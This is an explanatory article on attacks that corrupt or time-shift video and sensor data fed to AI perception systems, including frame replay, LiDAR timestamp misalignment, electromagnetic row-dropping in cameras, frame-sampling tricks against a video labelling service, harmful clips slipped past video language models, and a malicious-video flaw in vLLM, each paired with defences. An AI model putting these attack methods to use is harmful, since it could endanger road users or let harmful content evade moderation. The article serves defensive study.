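With authenticated encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to encrypt each packet and to compute a short tag from the contents. The receiver checks the tag and discards the packet if it does not match. Producing a valid tag without the key is practically impossible. An ordinary checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a packet can compute a new checksum to match.

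Suppose three groups of packets carry the words "do", "not" and "pay". An attacker who alters the second group cannot replace "not" with a word of their choice, because the receiver will discard the altered packets. But their loss leaves "do pay", which reverses the instruction.

Authentication can prove that a packet is genuine only if the packet arrives. If the tag also covers the sequence number, the receiver can rely on these numbers to detect gaps and reject an old packet that someone sends again. It can't determine whether an attacker or a full router queue caused a gap. A protected timestamp shows how old a delayed frame is if the clocks at both ends are correct.

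The end of a recording needs separate protection, because no later packet arrives to show that data is missing. The sender can state the total length in advance or send a protected closing message. For live video, regular messages can confirm that the camera is still connected.

A camera can sign a recording with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check whether the data has changed. If the signature covers the frame numbers and total length, the check also reveals removed frames or a missing end. But it cannot prove that the scene in front of the camera was genuine. Recompressing the video changes the data and invalidates the signature, so a platform that does this has to preserve the original or sign the new version itself.

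### Altering an unprotected stream

Some cameras have sent video without any of this protection. In *PETIoT* (2023), a security study of connected devices, researchers intercepted video sent from a Tapo C200 home camera to third-party playback software and reconstructed the whole stream. They concluded that an attacker in the same position could also replace, alter or drop every frame, and rated the severity of the weakness 8.8 out of 10. They demonstrated only interception, but their conclusion about alteration is reasonable because the video was not encrypted.

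An attacker with this access can falsify video with far fewer visible flaws than packet loss causes. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) describes replacing live video with an earlier recording and adjusting it as the light changes or objects move. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes painting plausible background over a real object in near real time. The aim is to make the detector miss the object without leaving a smear or gap that would make a viewer suspicious.

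The 2019 study proposes detecting replayed video by using the frequency of mains electricity, which varies slightly from moment to moment. These variations can leave a trace in a recording, and the trace in an old recording won't match the current variations. This check doesn't need a secret key, but it would be less useful for a camera far from mains-powered lights and equipment.

Repeating video frames can affect a model even when a person would not notice. Mumcu and colleagues simulated an attacker who could edit a surveillance feed by replacing one or two frames in every ten with copies. Replacing two in ten lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.80 for one detector and from 0.89 to 0.82 for another. This would probably cause more false alarms, which could lead operators to ignore a real one.

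Authenticated encryption blocks all these changes between the camera and the server. It does not help if the attacker has taken over the camera, because the camera holds the key and will give altered video a valid tag.

### Old sensor data with a new timestamp

The timing of sensor data can matter as much as its content in a self-driving car. Many of these cars combine camera pictures with data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The software pairs a picture with a laser scan if their timestamps are close enough, but it doesn't normally check whether the two show the same moment.

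*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, an attack that misaligns the timing of a self-driving car's sensor data. The attacker has access to the car's internal network and can disturb the shared clock, change timestamps, or impersonate a sensor and resend old scans. The pictures and scans are genuine, so checking each one for signs of editing would find nothing wrong.

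They tested two detection models by delaying one sensor by one frame. The figures below are average precision for cars, which is higher when a model finds more cars and makes fewer false detections.

| Model | No delay | Camera one frame late | LiDAR one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 84.1 | almost unchanged | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion | 88.8 | about 82 | 30.5 |

When both sensors were one frame late, BEVFusion's score fell to 9.6. A model that tracks cars depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay cut its accuracy by 73%. Delaying both sensors equally by five frames lowered the tracker's accuracy by only 1.4%, but random delays of up to five frames lowered it by 60.5%.

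The models probably missed fewer cars than the detection scores indicate. A detection counts only if the predicted box is close enough to the car's current position, and a model given an old scan may find the car but put the box where the car was earlier. MVXNet's test data has about ten laser scans a second, so a one-frame delay is about 100 milliseconds. The annotations in BEVFusion's test data are half a second apart, so a one-frame delay was half a second if the researchers used only annotated frames.

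For a car in traffic, however, detecting another vehicle in the wrong position can be as dangerous as failing to detect it. Shahriar and colleagues also ran the attack in a simulator with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Old laser scans caused the simulated car to fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

The researchers did not test the attack on a real car, but they did reproduce the clock attack on a network of four small computers that replayed recorded sensor data. An attacker would need access to the internal network and detailed knowledge of the system, and natural variation in delay could spoil the timing.

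Signed timestamps and sequence numbers would stop an outsider from changing the times or resending old scans. They would not be enough if the clock itself were wrong, because a genuine sensor would then sign the wrong time. Shahriar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several clocks and checking the sensor data against the car's measured motion. They also trained a detector to spot mismatched pictures and scans, which scored an AUC of 0.97 and 0.99 on the two datasets for constant delays, but only 0.92 and 0.88 for random ones. If the data may be mismatched, the system can slow the car down and leave more space.

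### Interference inside the camera

Network encryption doesn't protect the raw image on its way from a camera's sensor to its processor, because the encryption is applied later. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic interference to disrupt this connection without touching the wires. The result closely resembles packet loss. On the Raspberry Pi, a small computer they studied in detail, the hardware discarded image rows in which it found errors, and the next good row took the place of the missing one.

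Rows in a colour sensor alternate between blue-green and green-red filters. If one row disappears and the rest move up, the processor assigns the wrong colours to every row below it until another missing row restores the pattern. A single discarded row can produce a wide purple band. The hardware correctly rejected the damaged data and recorded the errors, but the later image processing did not account for the missing rows. Leaving an empty row in the right place would have kept the colours aligned.

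Jiang and colleagues tested eight cameras from up to 30 centimetres away. A single coloured band misled object detectors in up to 98.5% of attempts and face detectors in up to 80.4%. An attempt counted as successful if it hid, created or changed any object or face. They did only preliminary tests of attacks on a particular object.

The researchers could influence the position, width and number of the bands, but precise control is difficult. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) reports that stronger interference generally removes more rows, while the position of the bands depends on which packets the interference damages. The attacker also has to get very close to the camera and normally can't see its output.

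A newer defence checks pixels that the manufacturer has covered to block light. These should stay almost black whatever the camera is pointing at, so if their values rise, interference is a likely cause. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of up to 0.996 for this method, which needs no new hardware.

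Checking many rows makes the attack harder to hide. If interference has a 90% chance of escaping notice in one row, its chance of escaping in 50 independent rows is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

Real rows are unlikely to be fully independent, because one burst of interference affects several at once. The method also depends on rows reaching the processor, since discarding a row removes its covered pixels too. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a laboratory with the antenna 5 to 20 centimetres from the camera system.

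### Does a second sensor help?

A second sensor can reveal an attack on the first. If a camera shows an empty road and the LiDAR detects a truck, the car has a reason to slow down. But combining sensors does not guarantee this protection. In the DejaVu tests, both detection models depended so heavily on LiDAR that an intact camera stream could not make up for a late LiDAR scan.

An attacker could also try to deceive the camera and LiDAR at the same time. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attacker beside the road projecting a false object into the camera's view and adding matching points to the LiDAR data. The two signals must agree in position and arrive in the same processing cycle while the car is moving. Strong sunlight can weaken the projection. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, estimates that the timing would have to match to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds.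 It also notes that researchers have studied attacks on combined sensors much less than attacks on single sensors. A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder, but there is too little evidence to say by how much.

### Supplying a video that exploits sampling

Someone who uploads a video can mislead a model without interfering with the network, and encrypting the stream does not prevent this. In March 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, inserted an unrelated still image every two seconds, or about one frame in 50, into three of Google's own sample videos. They tested pictures of a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop in each video. In all 12 combinations, the service's top label for the whole video matched the inserted picture, with a confidence of 89% to 99%.

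Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues later worked out why in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017). They made a one-minute video of a building, then replaced one frame in every second with an image of a car. Every label was about cars when the car was in the first frame of each second, and about buildings when it was in any other position. The service's labels evidently depended only on the first frame of each second, so at 25 frames per second it ignored 96% of the video.

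The attacker in these experiments knew nothing about the model and could only submit videos and read the labels. The results apply to Google's service as it worked in spring 2017 and are only weak evidence of how it works now. Hosseini and colleagues also discussed removing frames, but they attacked the labels by inserting or altering images.

They suggested choosing frames at random as a defence. With one inserted image per second, only about 4% of randomly sampled frames would show it. They tested this indirectly by inserting the images at random positions. Even with two images per second, the service returned mostly the original labels and none for the inserted image.

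Random sampling is less effective when the aim is to hide something. In the two-minute video from the earlier example, 16 evenly spaced frames are about eight seconds apart, so a four-second clip can fit between them. If the model picks 16 frames at random instead, the attacker can no longer be certain of avoiding them, but the chance that all 16 miss the clip is still

(1 − 4/120)¹⁶ ≈ 58%.

Taking 30 evenly spaced frames would guarantee at least one from any four-second clip. Using more frames therefore helps more here than choosing them at random, although it requires more computation.

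A model may miss harmful content even when it samples a frame that shows it. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) inserted four-second clips of violence, crime or pornography at random points in ordinary videos, then asked five open video language models whether the videos contained that kind of material. On average, the models wrongly answered no for 99% of the violent clips, 91% of the crime clips and all of the pornographic ones.

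Sparse sampling alone probably can't explain such high rates. In a two-minute video, a randomly placed four-second clip should contain one of 16 sampled frames about half the time, so the models must often have received a harmful frame and still answered no. In another test, Cao and colleagues laid a half-transparent harmful clip over every frame, and the models still missed it in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One model's image-processing component recognised harmful material better than the full model did, which suggests that some information was lost when the model produced its answer.

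People could clearly see the inserted material, so this attack would work best on a platform where no one watches the whole video. The study did not include commercial models, and newer models may take more frames or use them better. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing frames for their relevance to the question and checking some random frames with a separate image model. The separate check takes extra computation but does not rely on the video model to notice a single unusual frame.

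### Files that attack the decoder

A damaged file can also be a security risk before it reaches a model. Decoders are complex programs, and a file with carefully chosen errors may make a decoder write to the wrong part of memory. In *The Most Dangerous Codec in the World*, Vasquez, Checkoway and Shacham (2023) generated H.264 files that followed the format's grammar but broke some of its other rules, and used them to find memory faults in Apple's iOS, several Android devices, the Firefox browser and the Windows version of the VLC video player.

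Software that serves AI models has had a similar problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a malicious video link could let an attacker run commands on a server that used vLLM, a program for running large AI models. The attack combined a decoder fault with an error message that revealed where data was in memory. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

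These faults are confirmed in real software, but that does not show that criminals have used them. They also have little to do with ordinary packet loss, because the attacker designs the file in advance. Authentication does not protect a service that accepts files from the public. Operators need to install updates promptly and run the decoder in a restricted environment, so that a fault in it does not give an attacker access to the rest of the server.

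### Refusing to answer when data is missing

A model could request missing data again or decline to answer, but it is hard to decide how much loss should trigger either response. A rule based on the average loss rate would not catch the deleted "not", which made up only 0.033% of the call.

A rule that made the assistant stop at every long gap would catch a gap caused on purpose, but it could make the assistant unusable. On a connection with 5% loss in bursts that average five packets, a ten-minute call has about 300 gaps. Under the Gilbert model, about 13% of them, or 40, last at least 200 milliseconds. One more, caused on purpose, would not stand out, and the assistant would interrupt the speaker about every 15 seconds.

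Refusal also creates a new risk, because an attacker who can block packets could make the service refuse every request. That may be acceptable for a bank transfer, where a delay does less harm than a wrong payment. But a driving system can't stop responding while the car is moving, and braking suddenly whenever data is missing could cause a collision.

How a voice assistant handles a gap in the audio should depend on the consequences of an error as well as the length of the gap. It can answer a general question despite a short dropout, but before it makes a payment it should repeat the instruction and wait for confirmation. If the user said "Do not pay this invoice" and the "not" was lost, asking "Do you want me to pay this invoice?" lets them correct the error, whether an attacker or a busy router dropped the word.
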